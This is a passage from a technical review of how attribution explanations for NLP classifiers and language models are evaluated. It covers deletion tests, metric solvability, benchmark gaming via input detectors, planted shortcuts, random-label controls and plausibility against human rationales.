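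For the fine-tuned version, almost no altered text exceeded the limit, whatever the replacement. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh say this is because fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to unnatural text. If so, the figures may be low because the fine-tuned model had become poor at detecting such text.

On SST-2, the smallest editor rewrote an average of 33.5% of tokens to change the fine-tuned model's prediction when the tokens were chosen by gradient size, 35.5% when they were chosen by occlusion and 44.6% when they were chosen at random. Integrated Gradients did no better than random, at 45.7%, but it used only five points on the line, far fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. For the instruction-following model on news articles, no method consistently beat random choices.

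This test leaves the original model unchanged, and most of the text the model receives looks normal. However, the editor adds evidence for the other label by design. In "The film was good", it could change the prediction by replacing "was" with "wasn't", even if "was" contributed nothing to the original output. The test therefore partly measures whether the highlighted positions are good places to insert new evidence. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the original model.

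### Faithful only for familiar changes

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen et al., Guide Labs, 2026) includes familiarity in its definition of faithfulness. The paper calls the two conditions described earlier agreement (the tolerance rule) and validity (the rule that only changes the model was prepared for in training are allowed). For most models, validity rules out replacing words with zero embeddings or random tokens, even when the scores accurately predict the result.

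Steerling-8B is a language model designed to meet the validity condition. Throughout training, it has to restore masked tokens, and the share that is masked varies from none to all. A token's attribution score is how much the output's logit falls when a mask token replaces that token. The model's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

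Attribution scores can disagree with a deletion test even when the test is valid. In the film example, occlusion would still greatly overestimate the effect of removing both "not" and "good", even if the classifier had been trained on millions of masked reviews. Under this definition, most existing models also have no valid deletion test. The definition seems to allow changes that produce normal text, such as replacing one name with another, but these changes test narrower claims than a score for every word.

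### Searching for the best score

Even with perfectly familiar text, there is another reason for doubt. Anyone who can compute a metric can also search for the explanation that does best on it. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, say that an explanation e* solves a metric m for a text x if no other explanation e scores higher:

$$m(x,e^*)\ge m(x,e)\quad\text{for all }e$$

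Occlusion provably achieves the best possible score on two metrics that researchers have used to compare attribution methods. The first measures whether removing the highest-scored word changes the predicted class. The second is the rank correlation between the scores and the fall in output when each word is removed alone. Occlusion uses those falls as its scores, so the correlation is always 1.

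The proof for the first metric relies on the assumption that the word whose removal most lowers the predicted class's probability is also the most likely to change the prediction. This always holds with two classes but can fail with more. Suppose the predicted class of three has a probability of 0.90. Removing one word lowers it to 0.45 and leaves the other two classes at 0.30 and 0.25. Removing a different word lowers it to 0.48 and raises another class to 0.52. Occlusion ranks the first word higher, but only removing the second changes the prediction.

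Comprehensiveness and sufficiency have no such ready-made solution, but they depend only on the order of the words, so a beam search can look for the best order. Zhou and Shah searched for the largest difference between the two measures, averaged over every possible number of removed words, using a RoBERTa classifier on SST-2:

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
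| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

Even the fastest version of the search, which keeps only one order at each step, reached 0.697 in 0.38 seconds per text, while LIME took 4.75 seconds.

If these metrics define a good explanation, there is little reason to use LIME or SHAP, and Zhou and Shah recommend the search to practitioners. Their recommendation makes sense for someone who wants to know which words to delete to change an output. But if the metrics are only a proxy for how the model reasons, it is circular to use them to judge a method that optimizes them. For any chosen method, one can build a metric on which it wins by measuring how close other explanations come to its scores. Sarpong and Commey give the simple example that if completeness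 is used to test faithfulness, every method that is complete by design passes automatically.

Zhou and Shah looked for signs that the search was exploiting the metrics. They tested it on a metric it had not optimized, the share of words that must be removed before the prediction changes. It did best, with 25.2% against 28.1% for LIME. It also kept its lead when they added random noise to the rankings, although its results worsened slightly faster than those of other methods. These checks are reassuring, but most of them still delete words from the input of a normally trained model, so a search that exploited the model's odd responses to broken sentences could also pass them.

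Hase and colleagues' results suggest that this can happen. On the normally trained SNLI models, random search had a sufficiency of −1.5, meaning that a small selection of words made the models slightly more confident than the full text did. After training on damaged text, sufficiency was 15.4. The same amount of searching no longer found such selections, probably because many of them had worked only when the input was unfamiliar to the models.

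### Better scores from the same explanations

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) improved ERASER scores by changing the model's behavior only on damaged text. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being useful once people optimize for it.

They placed a detector in front of a BERT classifier that predicts whether a text is normal, contains only the highlighted words, or is missing them. Normal text goes to the original classifier, so the prediction and explanation stay the same. If the text contains only the highlighted words, the system gives the predicted class a probability of 1, which produces the best possible sufficiency score. If the highlighted words are missing, it gives that class a probability of 0. In their example, a classifier gives "I like this movie. The acting is great" a 0.70 probability of being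 positive, which falls to 0.40 without the highlighted words. Adding the detector lowers the 0.40 to 0, so comprehensiveness rises from 0.30 to 0.70.

These are the results for film reviews with the top 10% of tokens highlighted, using ERASER's original definition, in which lower sufficiency is better:

| Highlights | Comprehensiveness before | Comprehensiveness after | Sufficiency before | Sufficiency after |
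|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

With the detector, random highlights had far better comprehensiveness than LIME had without it. The published results for random highlights are identical for film reviews and BoolQ, so one set may be a copying error, but random highlights with the detector also did far better than LIME without it on the three other datasets. The detector sometimes mistook normal text for damaged text, but this lowered the classifier's F1 score by at most 1.5 points on any dataset.

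There is a limit to how far both measures can improve together. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better and then add it to comprehensiveness. With the notation used earlier, the sum is

$$\bigl[f(R)-f(x)\bigr]+\bigl[f(x)-f(x\setminus R)\bigr]=f(R)-f(x\setminus R)\le 1$$

The sum of comprehensiveness and reversed sufficiency cannot exceed 1 because it is the difference between two probabilities. If the original confidence is 0.70, comprehensiveness can be at most 0.70 and reversed sufficiency at most 0.30. A perfect detector reaches both limits. On BoolQ with LIME, the sum rose from 0.16 to 1.00.

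The output for the full text, f(x), cancels out of this sum. Zhou and Shah's difference is the same quantity averaged over many cutoffs, so it too depends only on how the model treats altered text. Someone who controls that behavior can therefore control the combined score without affecting normal use.

The trick works because a detector can easily distinguish a handful of highlighted words, or a review with words removed, from a normal review. If the altered text were indistinguishable from real reviews, the detector would also have to change the model's predictions on real reviews. Training the model on masked text makes such text familiar but no harder to recognize, so it would not stop a developer who wanted to inflate the scores.

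Ordinary training doesn't include such a detector, so none of this implies that published scores are fraudulent. As with AOPC, comparing models is riskier than comparing attribution methods on one model, in this case because a new model may simply respond differently to damaged text.

A separate evaluator model doesn't solve the problem either. EVAL-X, a test from 2021, trains a second model on randomly masked text and checks whether it can recover the correct label from the highlighted words alone. It is meant to catch explanations that encode the prediction, for example by highlighting a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative". Hsia and colleagues highlighted the ten words in each review that were most typical of the predicted label in the training data. EVAL-X's accuracy on these words was 83.7%, compared with 92.5% for the original model on full reviews, a small enough drop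 to pass the test. Yet the highlights used no information about the original model except its predicted label.

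## Tests in which the right answer is known

In a deletion test, researchers infer which words mattered to a model from how it responds when words are removed. They can avoid this inference by arranging the training data, the prompt or the model so that they know in advance which words matter, then checking whether an attribution method identifies them. Sarpong and Commey point out that human rationales alone cannot show what a model relies on.

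### Planted shortcuts

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four common methods to a BERT sentiment classifier, using a sentence that contained the name "eastwood". One gradient method gave this token the highest score in the sentence, gradient × input and LIME gave it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier had linked certain names to a label would not know which method to trust.

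To find out which methods reveal such a link, they planted shortcuts, simple rules that determine the label, using invented tokens that did not occur in the data:

- Single token: "#0" means label 0, and "#1" means label 1.
- Token in context: "#0" and "#1" have these meanings only if a third invented token is also present.
- Ordered pair: "#0" and "#1" are both present, and the one that comes first gives the label.

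To make each planted example, Bastings and colleagues inserted the tokens at random positions in a real text and set the label according to the rule. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two rules that involve a pair of tokens, they also inserted one of the tokens alone into some normal texts without changing the label, so the model had to learn the combination.

Two checks confirmed that the models used the shortcuts. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, every model trained on the mixed data got at least 99.7% right. Models trained only on the original data got 50% right on the same texts, so nothing else in those texts revealed the label. Accuracy on normal texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, averaged over the three shortcuts.

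They then scored each attribution method by precision, the share of planted tokens among the top k, where k is the number of planted tokens in the text. They also recorded the rank of the lowest-ranked planted token. If the planted tokens are "#0" and "#1", and they rank first and ninth, precision is 0.5 and the recorded rank is 9.

The experiments covered BERT (2018) and an LSTM, an older recurrent network, on film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB) and on Wikipedia comments labeled as toxic or not. These are the precision results on IMDB:

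| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient × input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

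For BERT, the length of each token's gradient vector clearly worked best, with a precision of at least 0.99 in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. For the LSTM, this method's precision was only about 0.5 on every two-token shortcut, so it typically found one planted token and missed the other.

Configuration mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the components of BERT's gradient, instead of taking its length, cut precision to between 0.34 and 0.46, presumably because positive and negative components cancel out. For BERT, the table shows Integrated Gradients with a baseline of mask tokens. With padding tokens instead, its precision on the single-token shortcut in IMDB fell from 0.99 to 0.28. Using 1,000 points on the line instead of 100 rarely helped. LIME improved with 1,000 altered texts instead of 100, but gained little from 3,000.

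With the all-zero baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input had the same precision on BERT, to two decimals, in all nine combinations. It is odd for two different calculations to agree so closely, and the match may be due to a software fault, so these results deserve less weight.

The findings contradicted earlier advice. Other researchers had rejected gradient size because it is never negative. One group had followed earlier recommendations and averaged the components instead, which gave the planted token the top score only 12% to 13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues recommend gradient size to anyone who uses BERT and suspects that a simple combination of tokens determines the label. The results don't show that it is best for every purpose, because the planted tokens always supported the label. No method had to recognize a word that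 counts against the label, such as "good" in "not good". Each result also comes from a single training run.

### Data with nothing to find

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, reversed the design by training classifiers on sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so that no word or position carried any information. They then recorded which token each attribution method scored highest. One dataset mixed "table", "the" and full stops at random, another mixed full stops and commas, and in the third each sequence contained 20 different punctuation marks in random order. They trained BERT and ModernBERT (2024) ten times on each dataset, and the models did no better than chance, as intended.

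A method without any preference would put its top score equally often at each of the 20 positions. Kamp and colleagues measured the departure from this ideal with the Jensen-Shannon distance. If P is the observed distribution of top scores, U is the uniform one and M is their average, the distance is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i U_i\log_2\frac{U_i}{M_i}}$$

It runs from 0 (no bias) to 1. A method that always chose the first of 20 positions would get about 0.92. These are some of the results for position:

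| Method | BERT, words | BERT, stops and commas | BERT, 20 marks | ModernBERT, words | ModernBERT, stops and commas | ModernBERT, 20 marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Gradient × input | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Average of six methods | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

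Plain gradients had the strongest position bias in five of the six columns. For ModernBERT with full stops and commas, they strongly favored the start of the sequence. Kamp and colleagues measured lexical bias, a bias toward particular tokens, in the same way. In one example, Integrated Gradients favored full stops over commas. The largest lexical bias was 0.56, for plain gradients on ModernBERT with the 20 punctuation marks. ModernBERT had the lower position bias in 13 of 18 combinations of method and dataset, and BERT had the lower lexical bias in 15 of 18.

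Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did not reveal any of this. On the 20 punctuation marks, both measures were between −0.07 and 0.01 for every method. The models' outputs hardly depended on the input, so removing tokens could not change them much, whichever tokens a method had selected. Scores this close to zero would usually be interpreted as excellent sufficiency but terrible comprehensiveness. Kamp and colleagues suggest using such results to check the model, since they correctly indicate that it found nothing to exploit.

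A consistent preference found in this way may come from the model rather than the attribution method. Random labels guarantee only that no token is useful. A trained network can still respond a little more strongly to its first token, because of its pretraining or its random starting weights, and a gradient that picks out this token would reflect a real property of the network. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with the uniform distribution mixes the model's bias with the method's. The methods also differed on the same trained models, which is better evidence against them, although methods that measure different things could differ without any of them being biased.

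In a second experiment, the classifiers had to recognize statements of cause and effect in real text. Each input joined three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and the data included all six orders of each triple. If the same sentence contains the top-scored token in every order, that token should fall equally often in the first, second and third positions. For BERT, it fell slightly more often in the last. The biases were much smaller than on the random data. ModernBERT's ranged from 0.01 for LIME to 0.11 for a version of SHAP on the causal texts.

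In both experiments, the method that differed most from the others was usually the most biased. Kamp and colleagues take this as a hint that outlying explanations are less reliable. But the pattern follows partly from how the measures are defined, because if most methods are close to uniform, any method far from uniform must also be far from the rest.

### Formal languages

Researchers can also test interaction scores on artificial languages, whose rules specify exactly which symbols depend on each other. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, trained small networks to tell correct strings from strings with one altered symbol. In the simplest language, a string is correct if its first two symbols are identical. In another, a string must consist of properly nested round and square brackets. The networks reached 100% accuracy on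 training and test strings, so Jumelet and Zuidema assume that the networks had learned the rules.

An interaction method should then give its highest scores to pairs of symbols that depend on each other, such as an opening bracket and its partner. For each symbol, Jumelet and Zuidema ranked its interactions with the other symbols and scaled the partner's rank from 0 (weakest) to 1 (strongest). Random scores would give the partner an average rank of about 0.5.

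The results depended heavily on what replaced the missing symbols. On the bracket language, removing pairs of symbols together scored 0.68 when all-zero embeddings replaced them, but a perfect 1.00 when each bracket was swapped for one of the other type. The score for the Shapley interaction index, which extends Shapley values to pairs, rose from 0.56 to 1.00. Swapping the bracket type works because it preserves the nesting, but English has no obvious equivalent.

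Jumelet and Zuidema then ran a test in English, using a RoBERTa model (2019) trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. They checked whether each word interacted most strongly with the word it depends on in a parse tree. The table compares two kinds of replacement: all-zero embeddings, and symbols or words sampled by how often they occur. The Shapley-Taylor index is a variant of the Shapley interaction index.

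| Method | Brackets, zeros | Brackets, sampled | English, zeros | English, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing pairs | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

Sampling was better on brackets and worse on English for all three methods. Someone who chose a replacement based on the bracket results would therefore have chosen the worse one for English. Jumelet and Zuidema call this the attribution generalisation problem. However, the English test has no known right answer, because RoBERTa may judge grammar without relying much on the links in a parse tree. If so, a faithful method should not recover those links.

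### Known sources in a prompt

With generative models, researchers can plant the decisive evidence in the prompt instead of the training data. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, gave models a list of examples in which only one showed which rule applied. If "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", the rule could be to double the letters or to add two. An example in which "vvv" becomes "vvvvv" shows that the rule is to add two. If a model answers correctly, an attribution method should give this example one of the two highest scores.

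Ye and colleagues ran the experiments on six Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma 2 models that they had fine-tuned on the tasks. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and have 2 to 27 billion parameters. Removing each example in turn worked best, but this was almost guaranteed because the problem becomes unsolvable without the decisive example. Among the other methods, gradient size often beat Integrated Gradients, as it had for BERT. Gradient methods generally did worse on larger models. No method was reliable across tasks, and some often failed even when the model only had to look up a value listed in the prompt.

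*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) tests whether highlights show where an answer came from. In one example, the model has learned that the football club Newport County is based in Newport, but a passage in the prompt puts its headquarters in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage. In other cases, the passage is irrelevant, or the prompt contains two passages with different answers.

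They tested five models with up to 7 billion parameters, from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Qwen2.5 (2024). The four methods were occlusion, Integrated Gradients, attention and their own MechLight. MechLight finds the attention head (one of the parallel attention units in each layer) that most favors the model's answer over the competing one, and uses that head's attention weights as scores.

One measure was how much the five highest scores in a passage reduced uncertainty about the answer's source. With one conflicting passage, the reduction was typically about 20% for occlusion, 17% for MechLight and 9% for Integrated Gradients and attention. With two passages, it was about 25% for MechLight and 18% for occlusion. Sun and colleagues conclude that Integrated Gradients and attention are useless for showing how a model uses its context, although both did well on the usual faithfulness tests.

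That conclusion is too broad for Integrated Gradients. Another measure was the reciprocal rank of the answer word, which is 1 if that word has the highest score, 1/2 if it has the second highest, and so on. With one conflicting passage, the median was 0.345 for MechLight, 0.310 for Integrated Gradients and 0.175 for occlusion. Integrated Gradients was good at locating the answer in the passage, even though its scores were a poor guide to whether the model had used the passage at all. The test ran Integrated Gradients with only ten points on the line, fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues recommend.

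MechLight has an advantage over the other methods because it starts from the two competing answers and chooses a head according to which answer the model gave. In tests of whether the model used the passage or its memory, the choice of head already depends on the correct response.

All four methods became less accurate as passages grew longer. On long prompts with two passages, occlusion and Integrated Gradients tended to favor the later passage, while the attention-based methods tended to favor the earlier one. This pattern held when Sun and colleagues swapped the passages, so their content didn't cause it. As with the random sequences, the pattern may reflect the models as well as the methods. The cases were also easy by design, since the answer was a short phrase that appeared word for word in its source, and a text search for "Ankara" would have found the right passage.

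A method may also detect added evidence better than missing evidence. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used GPT-2 Small (2019) and pairs of texts that differed by a known change. They assigned scores to features extracted from the model's internal state, not to words. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method achieved 0.792 at identifying inserted sentiment but only 0.520 at identifying deleted sentiment.

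### Testing the tests

The same approach can be used on faithfulness tests themselves. If researchers know that one explanation is more faithful than another, they can check whether a test gives it the better result. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, call the probability of this the test's diagnosticity. For a test F and two explanations u and v,

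$$D(F)=P(u\succ_F v\mid u\succ v)$$

Here u ≻ v means that u really is more faithful, and u ≻_F v means that the test ranks it higher.

The difficulty is finding pairs for which the right order is known. Chan and colleagues took u from a real attribution method (LIME, occlusion, gradients or Integrated Gradients) and gave every token a random score for v. They compared six tests on BERT and an older convolutional network, using 8,000 pairs for each model and dataset. The table gives average diagnosticity over three datasets and the average number of model runs per explanation:

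| Test | BERT | Convolutional network | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Correlation of scores with output as words are added | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation of scores with output when each word is removed | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words removed before the prediction changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether removing the top word changes the prediction | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

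Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which combine high diagnosticity with few runs. The last test does so badly mainly because removing one word rarely changes a prediction. The real and random explanations therefore usually tie, and a tie counts as a failure.

The weak point is the premise that a real method's scores are more faithful than random ones. Chan and colleagues justify it on the grounds that real methods use information from the model and random scores do not, but a method can use that information badly, as averaged gradients did on the planted shortcuts. They prove that if the premise is wrong with probability at most ε, the estimate of diagnosticity is off by at most ε. If the premise were wrong for 5% of the pairs, the estimates could be off by five percentage points, which is more than the gap between the top three tests.

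Even if the premise is correct, distinguishing real methods from random scores is a weak requirement. Researchers use these tests to choose between real methods, and a test could reject random scores every time but still rank LIME and Integrated Gradients incorrectly. Diagnosticity also varies with the set-up. In the later comparison by Zhao and Aletras, ordinary comprehensiveness gave the real method the better score less than half the time. Shanklin and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a test can be reliable and still rest on the wrong definition of faithfulness.

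### Editing the model to create known cases

Random text is not a sensible comparison for explanations written in words, so *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) creates one by changing the facts a model relies on. One version of the model treats Berlin as the capital of France, and another treats London as the capital. Asked whether Paris is the capital of France, both should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital" is therefore faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. Causal diagnosticity is the share of pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations in which a test gives the faithful one the higher score.

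In the main experiments, the edit was simply new information in the prompt, and Zaman and Srivastava wrote or generated the explanations to match it. They applied seven tests to Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B (both 2024) on four tasks. Several of the tests alter the model's written reasoning, for example by replacing it with dots, and measure how much the answer's probability changes. Another, CC-SHAP, checks whether the prompt tokens that matter for the answer also matter for the explanation. These are some of the results:

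| Test | Fact checking, Qwen | Fact checking, Gemma | Analogies, Qwen | Analogies, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the reasoning with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.554 | 0.551 |
| Cut the reasoning short | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.501 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrase the reasoning | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.561 | 0.509 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.318 | 0.939 |
| Insert a random word in the question | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

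No test was reliably better than chance (0.5). Paraphrasing came closest, scoring significantly above 0.5 in five of eight combinations of task and model. On multi-step questions, no test did significantly better than chance. Experiments with Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters showed no consistent improvement with size.

The zeros in the last row come from ties. That test gives only a yes or a no, so both explanations usually get the same result. When Zaman and Srivastava turned the test with dots into a yes-or-no test, its score for Qwen on fact checking fell from 0.824 to 0.008. A score near zero therefore means that the test cannot distinguish the explanations, not that it ranks the wrong one higher.

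The known answers are also less certain than they seem. If an edit worked, the edited model should assign a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. It did so for nearly all the fact-checking pairs but for fewer than half of the analogies, perhaps because the edits contradicted well-known facts about capital cities. The analogy results, including CC-SHAP's 0.939, are therefore hard to interpret. In the fact-checking results, which are better evidence, the same test could do well on one model and badly on the other.

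### Do planted cues resemble natural ones?

A method that finds "#0" may still miss the cues that models learn from ordinary text. A planted token is rare, perfectly predictive and unrelated to the words around it, while evidence in ordinary text is often spread over many partly redundant words. A method can also do well on one planted cue and poorly on another. On the LSTM, gradient × input found every one-token shortcut in IMDB, but its precision fell to 0.35 when the shortcut depended on a second token.

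Failing such a test is more informative than passing it. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines a method as faithful for a class of models if it reaches some standard on every model in the class. A single failure therefore refutes a claim of faithfulness, which no number of successes can prove. Users also have little reason to trust a method with subtle cues if it misses an obvious one.

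This argument works only if the model used the cue. Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier on pictures in which the objects at the center and at the edge each indicated the label. The classifier reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge, so a faithful attribution method would have seemed to miss half the right answer. The shortcuts of Bastings and colleagues are less exposed to this problem because neither token in a pair determines the label alone.

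To remove doubt about the right answer, Zhang and colleagues set a network's weights by hand. The network counts the pixels of each color in an image, so every pixel of a given color contributes equally. DeepSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for neural networks, highlighted the right pixels but gave some positive scores and others negative ones, even when they were close together and similar in color. The opposite signs are a clear error, although a hand-built network that counts colors is very different from a trained language model.

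A failure on one kind of model is also weak evidence about other kinds. Gradient size did poorly on LSTMs, but that is no reason to avoid it on BERT. Planted tests are therefore most useful when developers run them on their own type of model, with the kind of shortcut they suspect. For a small classifier, this means training one extra model. Retraining a large generative model is usually too expensive, but developers can instead plant the evidence in the prompt, as Ye and colleagues did, if the model can already solve the task.

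## Plausibility and how people read highlighted text

Ordinary text has no planted right answer, so many studies measure plausibility, which is how closely attribution scores match human rationales. These rationales are the words that annotators marked as the reason for a label.

### Comparing highlights with human rationales

The annotators of the ERASER datasets followed different rules. For e-SNLI, they had to mark at least one word in the first sentence of a pair if the second followed from it, and at least one word in each sentence if the two contradicted each other. If neither was true, the pair was neutral, and they could mark words only in the second sentence. An explanation that highlights the first sentence of a neutral pair therefore counts as wrong, even if the model relied on that sentence.

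DeYoung and colleagues propose three measures of agreement. Token F1 combines precision, the share of highlighted tokens that annotators marked, with recall, the share of marked tokens that the explanation highlights. Span overlap uses intersection over union (IoU), the number of tokens two spans share divided by the number that either covers. If H is the highlight and R the human rationale, then

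$$\text{token F1}=\frac{2|H\cap R|}{|H|+|R|}\qquad\qquad\text{IoU}=\frac{|H\cap R|}{|H\cup R|}$$

A highlighted span counts as a match if its IoU with a human span is above 0.5. Span F1 is the F1 score computed from these matches, using whole spans instead of tokens.

Suppose an annotator marks "not worth your time" in "The film is not worth your time", and treat each word as one token:

| Highlight | Token F1 | IoU | Span F1 |
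|---|---|---|---|
| "is not worth" | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0 |
| "not worth your" | 0.86 | 0.75 | 1 |

The first highlight covers half the phrase and one extra word. Token F1 gives it partial credit and span F1 gives it none. For a single pair of spans, token F1 equals 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU), so the two measures disagree only because span F1 applies a cutoff to IoU.

The ERASER results for film reviews include a real case of this disagreement. One system selects some words and then classifies the review from those words alone. Training it on human rationales raised its span F1 from 0.012 to 0.124 but lowered its token F1 from 0.322 to 0.285.

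The third measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), suits scores that have no fixed cutoff. It ranks the tokens by score, computes precision and recall at every cutoff, and takes the area under the resulting curve. Suppose a method ranks the words of the example as "not", "is", "worth", "film", "your", "time", "The". The marked words come first, third, fifth and sixth, where precision is 1, 2/3, 3/5 and 2/3. Their average, 0.73, is a common estimate of the area.

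A random ranking scores roughly the share of tokens that annotators marked, so AUPRC means little without a baseline. On CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions, random scores reached 0.594, ahead of gradients (0.585) and LIME (0.544). Ties can also distort the result. On long reports of clinical trials, attention reached 0.506 and random scores 0.014. But if every token had the same score, the area under a straight line between the two ends of the curve would be (1 + 0.014)/2 = 0.507. Attention's high score may therefore come from many nearly identical weights.

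The choice of measure can change which explanation looks more plausible. In experiments on hate speech, *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) found a correlation of 0.78 between span F1 and token F1, but only 0.01 between span F1 and AUPRC.

Some studies ask people for ratings instead. *Disagreeing Rationales* instructs raters to score plausibility from 1 to 5 by considering whether they would have picked similar words. It also asks them to score faithfulness, although they see only the text, the highlights and the predicted label. None of these shows what the model used, so the faithfulness score probably measures plausibility again.

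### Why a faithful explanation can look wrong

Plausibility measures give low scores to faithful explanations of flawed models. No annotator would mark "Posting" as evidence of atheism, so the explanation that revealed the newsgroup classifier's flaw would score close to zero. A low score doesn't prove that the model is flawed, though. According to the review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a strange explanation may come from a flawed model or a flawed attribution method, and inspecting the explanation can't show which.

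*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (Wang and Wang, 2022) shows that an exact explanation can fail a plausibility test completely. Its example is a linear classifier of handwritten digits, for which weight times input is an exact explanation of each class's score. Wang and Wang changed the weights of the top left pixel so that it received the highest attribution score for every digit. Accuracy stayed at 79.51%, because the change raised the scores of all ten classes equally, but the share of images whose top-scored pixel lay in a box drawn around the digit fell from 100% to 0%. The example is somewhat artificial, since a contrastive explanation of why one digit scored higher than another would give that pixel a score of zero.

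Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, add an ethical objection. People want an explanation to help them understand a decision, whereas plausibility serves to persuade them that the decision was right. Their example is the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short". A model wrongly classifies it as negative because of the word "Iran", and replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would reverse the prediction. Annotators avoid giving a country's name as a reason, so a system trained to imitate their rationales learns to highlight "disappointed". The user then sees an innocent mistake instead of a prejudice. Jacovi and Goldberg compare this to the difference between an honest error and a lie.

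Choosing attribution methods by how well they agree with human rationales carries a milder form of the same risk, because it favors methods that fail to show when a model relies on spurious cues. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) argue in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* that human explanations are not the ground truth for a model's explanation, and that researchers should not use plausibility to evaluate or optimize explainable AI (XAI) methods.

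### When agreement with people matters

The basic argument for plausibility is that people have to read explanations. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, includes plausibility among its criteria because plausible explanations are easier for people to accept and interpret. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) goes further, calling plausibility a prerequisite for intelligibility. On this view, a useful explanation must be at least minimally intelligible and faithful.

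That claim seems too strong. A highlight on "Posting" is intelligible, and its implausibility alerts the developer. In *Why are so many studies measuring XAI wrong?*, Stumpf makes a more convincing complaint that many studies never test explanations with people. But testing whether people can use an explanation is different from testing whether it matches their expectations.

Agreement with human highlights is the right goal when the highlights are themselves the product. In the ERASER dataset of clinical trials, the task is to determine whether a treatment increased or decreased some outcome, and doctors marked the supporting passages. If a tool is meant to find such passages for a reviewer to check, overlap with the doctors' marks measures how well it works, whether or not the passages caused the model's answer. Low overlap can also help a developer decide which predictions to investigate,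 as long as nobody concludes from it alone that the attribution method is faulty.

### Whose rationale?

People disagree about rationales. On BoolQ, the average annotator had a token F1 of 0.617 against the majority vote of three annotators. Each annotator's own marks count toward that majority, so agreement between two people would probably be lower. An attribution method with a token F1 of 0.6 on this dataset may therefore be doing about as well as a person, even though the score looks low.

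Herrewijnen and colleagues object that comparing explanations with one reference rationale treats such variation as error. In hate speech detection, people with different backgrounds can give different labels and different valid reasons for them. Expertise also matters, since technical terms in a medical explanation may convince a layperson while a doctor notices a mistake. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend accepting several valid explanations for ambiguous tasks.

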